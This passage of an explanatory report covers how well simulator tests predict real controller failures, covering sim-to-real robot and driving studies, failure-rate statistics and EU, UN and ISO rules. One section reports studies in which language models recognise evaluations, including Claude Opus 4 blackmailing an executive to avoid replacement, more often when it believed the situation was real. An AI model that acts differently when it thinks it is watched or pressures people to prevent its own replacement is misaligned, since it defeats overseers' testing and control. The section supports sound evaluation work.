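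The progress scale improves the ranking, but a score of 3 out of 5 doesn't measure how often the robot will finish the job. *RoboWorld* is therefore much better evidence for choosing between policies than for predicting a success rate. Generated video may also be unreliable for finding failures. Hickok cites research in which released models of this kind often predicted success for runs that had failed.

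Jeon and colleagues also edited the opening images to look like places where testing a robot is difficult, such as a spacecraft or a nuclear facility. The scores from these scenes had a correlation of 0.970 with the ordinary leaderboard, so the new scenery hardly changed the ranking. The result does not show whether the ranking would be right in such places, because no physical robot ran there.

### Can a simulator find the situations that cause failure?

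A simulator can match a controller's success rate on the physical system without reproducing the situations in which it fails. For example, the controller could fail on 10 of 100 days in both the simulator and the physical system, but on entirely different days. Testing for this requires matched pairs of simulated and physical runs, and Hickok's study provides 225.

| | Success on real arm | Failure on real arm |
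|---|---|---|
| Success in simulator | 69 | 57 |
| Failure in simulator | 10 | 89 |

When a controller failed in the simulator, it also failed on the real arm in 90% of cases, but when it succeeded in the simulator, it succeeded on the real arm in only 55%. A simulated failure was therefore well worth investigating, while a simulated success gave little assurance that the controller would work on the arm. This difference arose because the simulator overestimated success, and a simulator that underestimated it could show the opposite pattern.

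The agreement rates for single controllers are also less informative than they look, because many outcomes would match by chance. GR00T had the same outcome in simulation and on the physical system for 56% of layouts, but given its success rates, about 47% would have matched even if the outcomes were unrelated. MolmoAct2's 91% is stronger evidence of agreement, although about 68% would have matched by chance because it failed so often in both settings.

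Simulated and real results agree better across broad kinds of situation than on individual episodes. In a separate experiment, Hickok trained one version of GR00T N1.6 on real demonstrations and another on simulated ones, then tested the first in the real world and the second in simulation on 906 matched episodes. Across 15 combinations of task and object type, the two versions' success rates had a correlation of 0.86. Both versions struggled most with unfamiliar kinds of object in the harder tasks. But only 66% of the paired episodes had the same outcome, and when both versions failed at a placing or moving task, they made the same type of mistake 47% of the time.

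Some of that disagreement comes from differences in the training data and starting positions, so the simulator's error is smaller than the disagreement implies. Still, the results suggest using this simulator to decide which kinds of task need more physical testing, not to predict the outcome of a particular attempt.

### Faults on a small car and its digital twin

An earlier driving study gives some evidence on whether responses to injected faults carry over to hardware. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) used a one-sixteenth-scale car on an 11-metre track and a simulated copy of both. They trained three kinds of neural network to keep the car on the road, with a separate version of each for the real and the simulated car. All six versions drove 50 laps without leaving the road.

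In these normal laps, the distributions of steering commands in simulation and on the real car were statistically indistinguishable, but the two cars took different paths. The real car made sharper and more frequent corrections. Stocco and colleagues suggest that noisy images and the delay between a command and the wheels' response caused the difference. Comparing the steering commands alone would have missed it, because that comparison doesn't account for how each command changes the next camera image.

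They then corrupted the camera images as the car drove, using 19 effects such as blur, fog and changes in brightness, each at five strengths. This gave 285 combinations of network, effect and strength. They ran each combination for one lap in each world.

| Type of corruption | Combinations | Clean laps in simulator | Clean laps on real track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 15 | 17 |
| Blur | 75 | 21 | 13 |
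| Weather | 60 | 4 | 7 |
| Brightness, contrast and saturation | 45 | 18 | 7 |
| Lower image quality | 45 | 30 | 35 |
| All | 285 | 88 | 79 |

The totals are fairly close, but the simulator greatly understated the harm from changes in brightness and overstated the harm from lower image quality. Stocco and colleagues also scored how badly each run failed. The score was the same in the simulator and on the real track for 165 combinations (58%), worse on the real track for 76, and worse in the simulator for 44.

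For deliberate attacks, the bias was the opposite, and the simulator often overstated the harm. The researchers designed a faint pattern to make the network steer the wrong way, and added it to the camera images either throughout the lap or only near a curve. None of the 36 attacks did more harm on the real track than in the simulator, and 16 did less. One of the networks failed in 8 of 12 attacks in the simulator and in none on the real track. Stocco and colleagues think the natural variation in real images weakened the pattern.

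These results come from one small car, with one lap per combination and separately trained networks, so the simulator isn't the only possible cause of the differences. The faults affected only the images, so the results don't show whether a controller's response to a jammed steering motor would carry over to the real car. Choi and colleagues' replays of drones and ground vehicles are more encouraging because they closely resembled physical tests with the same change, but those replays included disturbances recorded on the real vehicle.

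Stocco and colleagues followed up 86 tests that passed in simulation and found that 25 (29%) failed on the real car. To try to predict which ones would fail, they had the driving network repeat its prediction many times during each simulated run, with random parts switched off, and measured how much the answers varied. They treated large variation as a sign of uncertainty.

On the real car, 21 of the 42 runs with high uncertainty failed, compared with 4 of the 44 with low uncertainty. Testing only the uncertain runs would have roughly halved the physical testing and found 21 of the 25 failures. Stocco and colleagues describe this as missing 5% of failures, but they divide the 4 missed failures by all 86 runs. Divided by the 25 failures, the share missed is 16%. That may be acceptable for finding bugs early in development, but it is a lot to miss in a final safety check.

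An engineer can check directly whether a simulated fault behaves like a real one by sending the real tank's controller a false reading of 57 °C, while a second thermometer measures the true temperature and a separate switch cuts the power at 65 °C. In the simulator, the water takes about 30 minutes to heat from 57 °C to 65 °C. If the real tank takes 20 minutes, every simulated fault test has given the controller too much time to react.

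### Simulators that disagree with each other

Crashing full-size cars to check a simulator is rarely practical, so researchers also compare simulators with each other. The 2025 work on simulator ensembles relies on agreement between simulators, but agreement on failures can be rare.

*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) ran 592 scenarios in both a simple and a detailed simulator, with two driving systems, Autoware Mini and FrenetiX. The simple simulators used basic equations for the car's movement. For Autoware Mini, the simple simulator also supplied the exact position of every obstacle, while the detailed one produced laser-sensor data that the driving software had to interpret.

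The simple and detailed simulators gave the same result in 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware and 62.3% for FrenetiX. Nearly all of these matching results were passes. Both simulators showed a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios, or about ten of the 592. When one simulator showed a failure, the other also showed it in 6.5% to 25.4% of cases, depending on the driving system and on which simulator showed the failure first. An overall agreement of 78.5% is therefore a poor measure of whether two simulators find the same dangers.

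The simple simulator did worst when another car cut in front of the automated one. Six test campaigns using it ran about 610 scenarios each and found no failures that the detailed simulator confirmed. Campaigns that used only the detailed simulator ran about half as many scenarios and found an average of 129 failures.

Sorokin and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from a scenario's settings, such as a pedestrian's speed, whether the two simulators would agree. They ran the scenario in the simple simulator when the classifier was confident of agreement, and in the detailed one otherwise. On average, this found 156 confirmed failures per campaign, compared with 74 when every scenario ran in the detailed simulator for the same length of time. It also needed 31% fewer detailed runs. These figures exclude the time needed to train the classifier, which took 7.4 hours of paired runs for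 Autoware.

The method finds failures quickly, but it doesn't show that the remaining scenarios are safe. The researchers reran a sample of scenarios that had passed in the simple simulator, this time using the detailed one, and 20% failed for emergency braking and 16% for FrenetiX. The detailed simulator also only approximates a real car, and both simulators can contain the same error.

### When a controller recognises the test

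More accurate physics can't remove every difference between simulated and real results when a language model is in control. A thermostat gives the same command for 61 °C whether the reading comes from a real tank or a simulated one. A language model also receives a history of messages and readings, and may use them to infer that it is being tested. If that changes its commands, the simulated run may provide little evidence of how it will behave with real equipment.

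Language models can often tell tests from real use, at least in text. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from both sources and asked models to sort them. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for people. Models and people both found tests easier to spot when the transcripts showed an AI agent carrying out a task, as a controller does.

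Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company where it could blackmail an executive to prevent its own replacement. The model did so in 55.1% of runs when it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% when it stated that the situation was a test. This doesn't prove that recognising the test caused the better behaviour, because the researchers did not control which belief the model had in each run. Something else in its reasoning could have affected both the belief and the action. Both studies are from 2025 and used text-based tasks, so their percentages shouldn't be applied to current models or to physical control.

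An agent might recognize a simulator from small details. The tank's temperature might follow the heating equation to the last decimal place, the clock might jump forward between readings, or a thermometer might go a month without missing a reading. In Hickok's study, the agent saw computer-generated images in simulation and real camera images on the physical system. If this changed its behavior, the effect would be part of the 20-point gap in success rates. The recorded failures look more like physical trouble, since the arm knocked the light bin, disturbed other objects or missed the target position. But comparing success rates can't separate physical trouble from a reaction to the images.

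An engineer could test whether the language model responds to signs of a test by changing only those signs and keeping the simulated tank the same. One set of runs would have perfectly smooth readings and a system name such as "tank-sim". The other would have a realistic name, ordinary timestamps, and the noise and gaps found in a real tank's log. Noise alone can change a command near 58 or 62 °C, so a plain thermostat should receive the same two sets of readings for comparison. If the language model's commands change much more than the thermostat's between the two sets, especially after a fault, the model is probably responding to signs of a test as well as to the water temperature.

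## How much do failure-free simulated runs prove?

Suppose the tank controller runs for 3,000 simulated days and the water never reaches 70 °C. The true failure rate may still be above zero. A controller that overheats the water on average once in 10,000 days would pass this test about three times in four. However, the failure-free run does put an upper limit on the failure rate.

### The rule of three

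If a controller fails with probability p on any one day, it gets through n independent days without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the failure rate at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a system runs for n simulated days without a failure, its daily failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 failure-free days, the limit is about 0.1% a day. A tester who always uses this method will set the limit too low at most 5% of the time.

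A rate of 0.1% is still high for a dangerous failure. A company with 10,000 such tanks could have ten overheat every day. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes 3 million simulated days without a failure. At 72 minutes each, those days would take about 410 years of running time, though many computers can share the work.

If some runs fail, the limit rises. It is the highest failure rate at which the observed number of failures or fewer would still occur at least 5% of the time. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) gives the exact formula.

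| Failures in 3,000 runs | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.16% |
| 2 | 0.21% |
| 5 | 0.35% |

When a tester repairs the controller after a failure, the count of failure-free runs restarts at zero, because the repaired controller is a new one. The tester can't delete the failed run and keep the other 2,999.

Choosing the best of several controllers also weakens the result, because the chosen one may only have been lucky. Vincent and colleagues show that if an engineer tests 20 versions and picks the one with the lowest upper limit on its failure rate, confidence in that limit can fall from 95% to 36% (0.95²⁰). To keep 95% confidence overall, the engineer must calculate each version's limit at 99.74% confidence. Showing a failure rate below 0.1% then takes about 6,000 clean runs per version instead of 3,000.

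### Which runs count

The formula assumes that the tester draws each run at random from the conditions of use. If real households sometimes run three baths in a row and simulated households never do, the limit applies only to households that don't.

The runs also have to be independent. A thousand repeats of one deterministic run count as one run, and a single clean run shows only that the failure rate is below 95%. Partial dependence is harder to notice. A tester might create 100 household routines and run each with 30 seeds that change only the sensor noise. If the routine alone determines whether the water overheats, those 3,000 runs count as only 100, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 3%.

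He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, derive a formula for such cases. They apply it to training examples, but the same arithmetic holds for the average of any set of test results. If the results of N runs have an average correlation of ρ with one another, they are worth about

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent runs. With 3,000 runs and a correlation of only 0.01, this gives 97.

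Finally, the 0.1% limit assumes that the test oracle detects every failure. If it detects only half, the limit is 0.2%. If it reads a thermometer at the bottom of the tank and the dangerously hot water is always at the top, it misses every case of overheating, and the 3,000 passes put no limit on how often overheating happens.

### How many miles would road testing need?

The best-known use of this arithmetic is a 2016 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. Their benchmark, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, matching it takes

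3 / (1.09 / 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years.

Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes much longer. Suppose their true death rate is 20% lower. Over 5 billion miles, the expected number of deaths would be about 55 with human drivers and 44 with the driverless cars, a difference barely large enough to distinguish from chance. The same hundred cars would need about 225 years to drive that far. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars went on sale.

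Paddock told Automotive Fleet that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles at the time, and that even 10 million would be too few to draw statistical conclusions. Ten million miles without a death would put the upper limit on the death rate at 30 per 100 million miles, about 27 times the human rate.

Testing for less serious events takes far fewer miles because they are more common. At the human rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, about 1.6 million crash-free miles would be enough. But Thomas (2016) pointed out in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, an email discussion of the study, that such figures hold only if the test cars meet the same conditions as human drivers, and equally often. A million miles on dry suburban roads can't be compared with a national average that includes ice and fog.

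Waymo has since compared its serious crashes on public roads with a human benchmark, but it gathered that evidence by operating the service. A simulator can supply miles before deployment, though simulated miles may not show how the system would perform on real roads.

### Adding the simulator's error

Take one situation from real use, such as a particular day in a particular house. If the real tank overheats on that day, the simulated tank either overheats too or doesn't. The real failure rate is therefore the sum of two parts:

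P(real failure) = P(fails in both) + P(passes in simulation, fails in reality).

The first part can't be larger than the simulated failure rate. If g stands for the second part,

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + g.

Vincent and colleagues derive a similar bound that requires the user to supply the largest possible gap between the two rates. They acknowledge that this number may be hard to specify. A tester can get it from paired trials, by running the same situation in the simulator and on the real tank. In Hickok's 225 pairs, 57 passed in simulation and failed on the real arm, so g was about 25%.

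Suppose 100 paired trials of the tank, drawn at random from real use, include no such case. The rule of three also applies to g, and with n = 100 it gives an upper limit of 2.95%. Adding the 0.1% from the 3,000 clean simulated days gives an upper limit of about 3.05% on the real failure rate. A million clean simulated days would reduce the 0.1% almost to zero but would not change the 2.95%.

Each of the two limits has a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one is too low can be as high as 10%, and their sum holds with only 90% confidence. To get 95% overall, the tester has to divide the 5% between the two limits. Simulated runs are easy to add, so it makes sense to give most of it to the paired trials, for example 4.5% to them and 0.5% to the simulation. The limits are then about 3.1/n for the paired trials and 5.3/n for the simulated runs, where n is the number of trials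 or runs of that kind.

| Clean simulated days | Paired trials, none passing only in simulation | Limit on the real failure rate, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 100 | 3.23% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 3.05% |
| 3,000 | 1,000 | 0.49% |
| 1,000,000 | 3,000 | 0.10% |

Showing that the real failure rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 real trials, as many as it would take without a simulator. If the real tank passed all 100 trials, those trials alone put its failure rate below 2.95%, slightly lower than either limit in the table for 100 pairs. For a controller that almost never fails, the simulated runs don't improve this limit.

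Simulated runs tighten the upper limit on the real failure rate when failures are common and the simulator predicts them. Suppose 10 of the 100 real trials fail, and the same 10 fail in simulation. The real trials alone give an upper limit of about 16%. If 100,000 simulated days also show a failure rate of 10%, combining them with the real trials lowers the limit to about 13%.

### Testing rare conditions more often

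In plain random simulation, nothing goes wrong on most days. Suppose the thermometer sticks on one day in 1,000, and the controller lets the water overheat on a fifth of those days. The controller then fails on 0.02% of days, so a test of 1,000 random days has about an 80% chance of showing no failures.

In importance sampling, the tester simulates the rare condition more often than it occurs in real use, then corrects for this by weighting each run. A run's weight is the probability of its condition in real use divided by the probability of that condition in the test. Here the tester makes the thermometer stick on half of the 1,000 simulated days.

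| | Stuck thermometer | Ordinary day |
|---|---|---|
| Share of days in use | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Share of days in the test | 50% | 50% |
| Weight | 0.002 | 1.998 |
| Days tested | 500 | 500 |
| Failures | 100 | 0 |
| Failures × weight | 0.2 | 0 |

The estimated failure rate is 0.2 / 1,000 = 0.02%, which is correct. Without the weights, the estimate would be 10%, or 500 times the true rate.

A guided search for failures gives no failure rate by itself. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes such a search on a commercial driverless truck system. Another vehicle merges into the truck's lane while perception errors make the truck misjudge that vehicle's position. The search found failures where random testing had found none. Both results can be right, because the search targets errors that random testing seldom samples. To turn the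 failures into a rate, a tester needs to know how often each pattern of errors occurs on the road and how often the search tried it. The same applies to the 460 hazards that DriveFI found.

The weights are only as accurate as the tester's estimate of how often each fault occurs in real use. If thermometers actually stick on one day in 100, the true failure rate is about 0.2%, ten times the estimate. Simulating more days would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* to earlier work that used importance sampling to estimate the safety of driving software. They argue that real conditions are hard to model and that an error in the model biases the result.

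The test also has to be able to draw every condition in which the controller fails, because weighting the results cannot make up for a scenario that the test never ran. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) includes this requirement in its definition of the method. Automatic samplers can easily violate it. In an example from *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025), a system fails in three separate regions of its inputs. One of the samplers missed the third region, which biased its estimate of the failure probability. To reduce this risk, He and colleagues always give every scenario on their list some chance of selection.

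Even the correct estimate of 0.02% is less certain than it looks. None of the 500 ordinary days had a failure, but by the rule of three their failure rate could still be as high as 0.6%, which is 30 times the estimate. A single failure among them would have raised the estimate from 0.02% to 0.22%. Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed to test for dangers the tester already suspects, but ruling out other dangers still takes many ordinary runs.

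Uneven weights also make the runs less informative, since a few runs can decide the result. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) explains that when the test conditions match real ones poorly, the weights vary widely and the failure estimate becomes inaccurate. After running 50 weighted trials on a real robot arm that picks up a banana, He and colleagues calculated that these were equivalent to only 12.44 equally weighted trials. Their improved controller had an estimated failure rate of 3.72%, compared with 8.53% for the alternative. With so few effective trials, that difference is weak evidence of an improvement.

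### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

Often the question is how well a controller works on average, and here a few real trials can make a large number of simulated ones useful. The method is called prediction-powered inference. It treats each simulated result as a prediction of the real one and uses paired trials to measure how far the predictions are off:

estimate = average of all simulated results + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs.

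Suppose a tank controller keeps the water warm on 90% of 2,000 simulated days. A tester repeats 60 of those days, chosen at random, on a real tank. On these 60 days, the controller succeeds 51 times in simulation (85%) and 45 times in reality (75%). The simulation overstates the success rate by 10 percentage points, so the estimated real rate is 90 − 10 = 80%. The real trials alone would give 75%, but the 60 days happened to be harder than average in simulation, and the method corrects for that.

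The method helps only if the differences between real and simulated results vary less than the real results do. If real and simulated results vary equally, the correlation between them must be above 0.5.

Badithela and colleagues applied the method to robot arms and called their version SureSim. They tested how well a controller trained only to put a tomato on a plate handled other objects, using a collection of about 120, mostly toy kitchen items. They scored each attempt from 0 to 1, with partial credit for a successful grasp. They also tested π0, a general-purpose robot model, after training it further on seven objects. For each comparison, they used 60 paired trials and calculated 90% confidence intervals.

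| Controller | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato controller | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| π0, three easier starting positions | −0.05 | None |

For the tomato controller, 700 extra simulated objects narrowed the interval from 18.7 to 16 percentage points. But further simulation soon adds little. With π0, the interval had almost stopped shrinking after 500 extra simulated objects, because the 60 pairs limit how narrow it can get, just as they set a minimum for g.

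The guarantee assumes the paired objects and the extra simulated objects come from the same population. In this study, the paired objects came from the physical collection, and the extra objects came from a library of 3D models, from which the researchers had removed types with no real counterpart. If the library objects were easier to grasp on average, the correction would not remove the resulting error, because it compares real and simulated results only for the paired objects. Badithela and colleagues say an ideal study would draw both groups from one large set of real objects with matching 3D models, but no such set exists yet.

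Exact pairs are often impossible to arrange, and two newer methods don't need them. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network to predict a real result from a description or picture of the situation. The network can learn from simulations, older versions of the controller or tests in another country. Real trials kept out of the training then correct its average error. In one test, results from five earlier versions of a driving system reduced the variance of the estimate for the newest version by 38.4%, about as much as running 1.6 times as many trials would. But the "real" results in this test came from a closed-loop simulator standing in for the road. The method also reduced the variance for a physical robot arm that stacks blocks, using 100 real trials and 5,000 simulated ones.

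*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) uses simulators only to decide how to bet on real trials. For every possible failure rate, a program starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against that rate before each real result. If the rate is the true one, the bets are fair, and the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The program therefore rules out any rate against which its wealth reaches 20, and the remaining rates form the interval. A bad simulator leads to bad bets and a wider interval, but the interval remains valid, and the tester may stop at any time.

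The reported intervals are about 52% narrower on average than those of nine other methods, and 32% narrower with 30 or fewer real trials. The nine did not include SureSim, so these figures don't show how much the method improves on SureSim.

The betting rules also imply the same limit on clean runs. The program may never bet so much that its wealth could become negative, so its wealth from betting against a failure rate p can grow by a factor of at most 1/(1 − p) after each clean trial. After n clean trials, that wealth is at most 1/(1 − p)ⁿ, which reaches 20 when (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, the same condition that gives the rule of three. Even with predictions from a perfect simulator, the program can't get the limit below 2.95% after 100 clean real trials.

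The savings from all these methods therefore apply mainly to controllers that fail fairly often. If a tank overheats once in 10,000 days, 60 real days will almost certainly include no failure to measure the simulator's error against. Luo and colleagues leave estimating rare, extreme outcomes to future work.

### Conditions nobody put in the simulator

No number of simulated days can show what the controller does in situations the simulator leaves out. For example, limescale might build up on the heater, a power cut might reset the controller's clock, or a guest might tell the language model to make the water "as hot as it goes".

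If conditions missing from the simulator occur on one day in 200 and the controller fails every time, it will fail on at least 0.5% of real days, even after a billion failure-free simulated days. Importance sampling doesn't help, because it can only reweight simulated runs, and none of them include the missing conditions.

Records from real homes can at least show how often conditions occur that the simulator lacks. If an engineer checks 600 randomly chosen days and finds no such conditions, the engineer can use the rule of three to conclude with about 95% confidence that they occur on fewer than 0.5% of days. But the engineer has to recognise a missing condition, and a log of temperatures and commands may show nothing unusual while limescale builds up.

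Paired trials can also expose these conditions if the tester takes the situations from real use. It is easier to pick situations from the simulator's list and set them up in a laboratory with a new heater, a reliable power supply and no guests, but a hundred clean pairs chosen that way limit g only for the conditions on that list.

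## What do regulators accept simulator results as evidence for?

Before a manufacturer can sell a driverless vehicle in the European Union, a national authority has to approve its design, a step called type approval. A 2022 European Commission regulation allows simulator results as part of the evidence, but approval cannot be based on simulation alone. The regulation covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a set area or along a fixed route, and cars that park themselves.

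### What simulation can replace in European approval

The manufacturer has to show that the vehicle will not put its occupants or other road users at more risk than manually driven vehicles do, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. Simulation can support this argument, especially for scenarios that are hard to stage on a track or a public road. If the manufacturer uses simulation, it must also show that the simulator is valid for the scenario in question and that its results correlate with physical tests.

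The authority must also conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests, which simulation can't replace. These include at least five minutes of lane keeping, a pedestrian dummy that crosses at 5 km/h, a cyclist dummy that crosses at 15 km/h, and a vehicle ahead that brakes at 6 m/s² or more. Each test is required unless its scenario lies outside the conditions the vehicle is designed for.

These physical tests can catch a gross error in the vehicle or the simulator, but they are too few to measure a low failure rate. Even 300 passes in randomly chosen situations would only support a failure rate below 1% per situation, and the authority doesn't choose its tests at random. The claim that the vehicle is as safe as a human driver therefore depends mostly on the manufacturer's own simulations, test drives and analysis. The authority spot-checks the manufacturer's argument.

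### Faults in the approval tests

Approval requires fault injection. The authority must check how the driving system reacts to a fault in any individual unit, and testers create the fault by applying the signals that a broken unit would send. They may also induce errors to see whether the vehicle detects a failure and stops safely. Before each test, they must verify that the vehicle is in the intended condition, either free of faults or with the specific fault under test. Joy's robot-arm study lacked this check, and several of the delivered faults differed from the requested ones.

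The required test covers one unit at a time, so it can miss failures with a shared cause. If testers had injected a fault into one of Ariane 501's inertial units, the other would have taken over correctly, but the rocket was lost because the same error shut down both.

The European Commission's 2026 amendment adds specific fault tests for automated valet parking. Testers interrupt the wireless link to the car park's equipment, disconnect a sensor that monitors the car's path, cause a critical fault in the car park's equipment, and disable a relevant system in the vehicle. They also cover a sensor while the car is driving. The amendment leaves the earlier rules on simulation, induced errors and simulator credibility unchanged.

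### What makes a simulator credible

A credibility assessment is a documented judgement of whether a simulator is good enough for a stated use. The regulation bases the assessment on five properties.

| Property | What the manufacturer examines | Example for the water tank |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What the simulator can do, and the risks of using it | It can simulate a stuck thermometer but not limescale |
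| Accuracy | How well it reproduces measured data | The simulated water warms as fast as the real water |
| Correctness | Whether its data and algorithms are sound | Halving the time step barely changes the result |
| Usability | The training and experience its users need | The tester knows that the model assumes one temperature throughout the tank |
| Fitness for purpose | Whether it suits the operating conditions and the planned test | It suits a test of slow overheating, but not of hot water collecting at the top |

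The assessment permits a range of uses for a simulation tool rather than certifying its general quality. How thorough it must be depends on how badly a mistake could hurt someone and how much the simulated results influence the driving system. Some tools need a full assessment, some need none, and for others the assessor decides.

If a model has random elements, the manufacturer must describe how much its results vary and be able to rerun it deterministically. For the tank, an engineer would report how widely the highest water temperature varies across seeds, and save each seed so that any run can be reproduced. A simulator whose timing depends on the computer's load would fail the second requirement even if every seed were fixed.

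The manufacturer must also keep every version of the simulator that generated data for certification, and be able to trace each result to the version and settings that produced it. All of this goes into a "simulation handbook", which the authority may audit. The authority may also run its own physical tests to check the complete simulator.

### Validation and uncertainty

To validate the simulator, the manufacturer compares its results with the real world. It can compare single values such as how often a sensor detects an object, changes in a car's position and speed over time, or events such as the moment of braking. The regulation sets no numerical threshold for agreement, so the manufacturer chooses the tolerance and has to justify it for the purpose of the test.

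This flexibility is reasonable because parking and motorway simulators need different precision, but it makes the quality of the assessment depend heavily on the assessor. The examples of suitable measures also omit the most useful one for safety, the share of situations in which the vehicle passes in simulation but fails in reality.

Another clause, which is harder to satisfy, requires the manufacturer to choose enough validation scenarios for the simulator to "perform in the same manner" in scenarios outside that set. In Ranawaka and colleagues' robot simulator, the size and direction of the error varied from task to task. Adding validation scenarios reduces this problem, but no finite set can guarantee that the simulator will perform the same way in other scenarios.

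The manufacturer also has to estimate the uncertainty in the simulator's inputs, parameters and structure, and calculate how it affects the results. For the tank, suppose the heater's true power is between 1.9 and 2.1 kW and the water's mass is between 95 and 105 kg. Ignoring heat loss, the time to heat the water from 62 to 70 °C is

t = (m × 4,186 × 8) / P,

where m is the mass and P the power in watts. The usual values give 27.9 minutes, but the possible range is 25.2 to 30.8 minutes. A controller that cuts the power after 26 minutes would pass in the standard simulation and could still let a real tank overheat. If the uncertainty is large enough to matter, the manufacturer has to add a safety margin, which here would mean requiring the controller to act within 25 minutes.

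A sensitivity analysis shows which parameters most affect the result. Raising the water's mass by 5% lengthens the heating time by 5%, while raising the heat loss by 5%, from 140 to 147 watts, lengthens it by only about 0.4%. It is therefore better to measure the mass accurately before refining the heat loss estimate.

The regulation separates uncertainty that better knowledge could reduce, such as the heater's power, which an engineer can measure, from variation that testers can only estimate, such as when someone will run a bath. Uncertainty in the model's structure is the hardest kind to estimate, and the regulation suggests comparing different modelling approaches. For the tank, that could mean comparing the one-temperature model with one that has separate layers of water.

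### The UN rules voted in June 2026

In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations voted on two instruments for automated driving. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), both require the manufacturer to show, in a safety case (a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence), that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

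That standard is stricter than a comparison with average traffic, which includes drunk and distracted drivers. It is also harder to check statistically, because no national crash record separates careful drivers from the rest.

Validation combines simulation, track tests and real-world driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that test environments, including virtual tools, must meet strict credibility criteria. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a late amendment on this point, which was included in the text of the global regulation that went to the vote. The amendment requires manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain (the set of programs that together produce the virtual test) and identify its limitations.

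The new instruments put less weight on fixed tests than many vehicle rules do. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the instruments rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring in use than on strict pass/fail criteria. An April 2026 European Commission proposal for the accompanying guidance would let assessors use simulation for some confirmatory tests, which check the manufacturer's safety claims. GlobalAutoRegs notes that these tests would have to stay within the simulator's scope and capability. The proposal explains the draft regulation, so it is not itself a legal requirement.

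Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force, although UN News reported in June that it would take effect in about a month. The formal notification from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of the countries and organisations in the agreement object, the regulation will be adopted and enter into force around the end of January 2027. It will not bind any that object or give notice that they won't apply it from that date.

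The global regulation works differently. A successful vote formally establishes it, and each country in that agreement then starts its own process to adopt some or all of it, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). A country that decides it can't do so must explain why in writing. The vote therefore did not create a binding rule for driverless cars in the United States, where no federal safety rule specifically for automated driving was in force in May 2026.

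### A standard for the whole test environment

These rules require credible simulators, but manufacturers and authorities also need a common method for judging them. On 7 October 2026, the International Organization for Standardization published one, ISO/PAS 34506. It is a "publicly available specification" (PAS), which the organisation can publish faster than a full standard. According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, the method examines how well the virtual environment performs, how its makers developed it, and how testers use it. Results from this method can support an application under No. 185 but don't replace that regulation's own requirements.

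The scope published by ISO (2026) includes open-loop and closed-loop tests. It excludes the driving system's performance and the validation of individual models, such as a model of one sensor. A car could therefore crash in every run in a qualified environment, because qualification only means that the environment is suitable for testing the driving system.

Validating only the complete simulator can miss errors in individual models that cancel each other out. Suppose a real tank holds 100 kg of water, and the simulated tank has 10% too much water and a heater 10% too strong. Both tanks warm at the same rate, so a test that compares only warming would pass. If someone then replaces 10 kg of water at 60 °C with water at 10 °C, the real tank cools by 5 °C and the simulated one by about 4.5 °C. Checking the heater and the water separately would reveal both errors. The European regulation allows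 manufacturers to validate individual models, the complete simulator or both, and doing both gives better protection.

The specification may also need updating for newer simulators. The policy lead at Wayve, a driverless-car developer that contributed to it, told Highways News that the company hopes the specification will develop to cover the latest simulation methods.

### A simulator in place of animal trials

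In January 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted a simulator of type 1 diabetes as a complete substitute for animal trials of certain insulin treatments. These included automatic controllers, which work much like the one on the water tank. A sensor measures the patient's glucose, an algorithm chooses an insulin dose and a pump delivers the dose, which can be fatal if it is too large.

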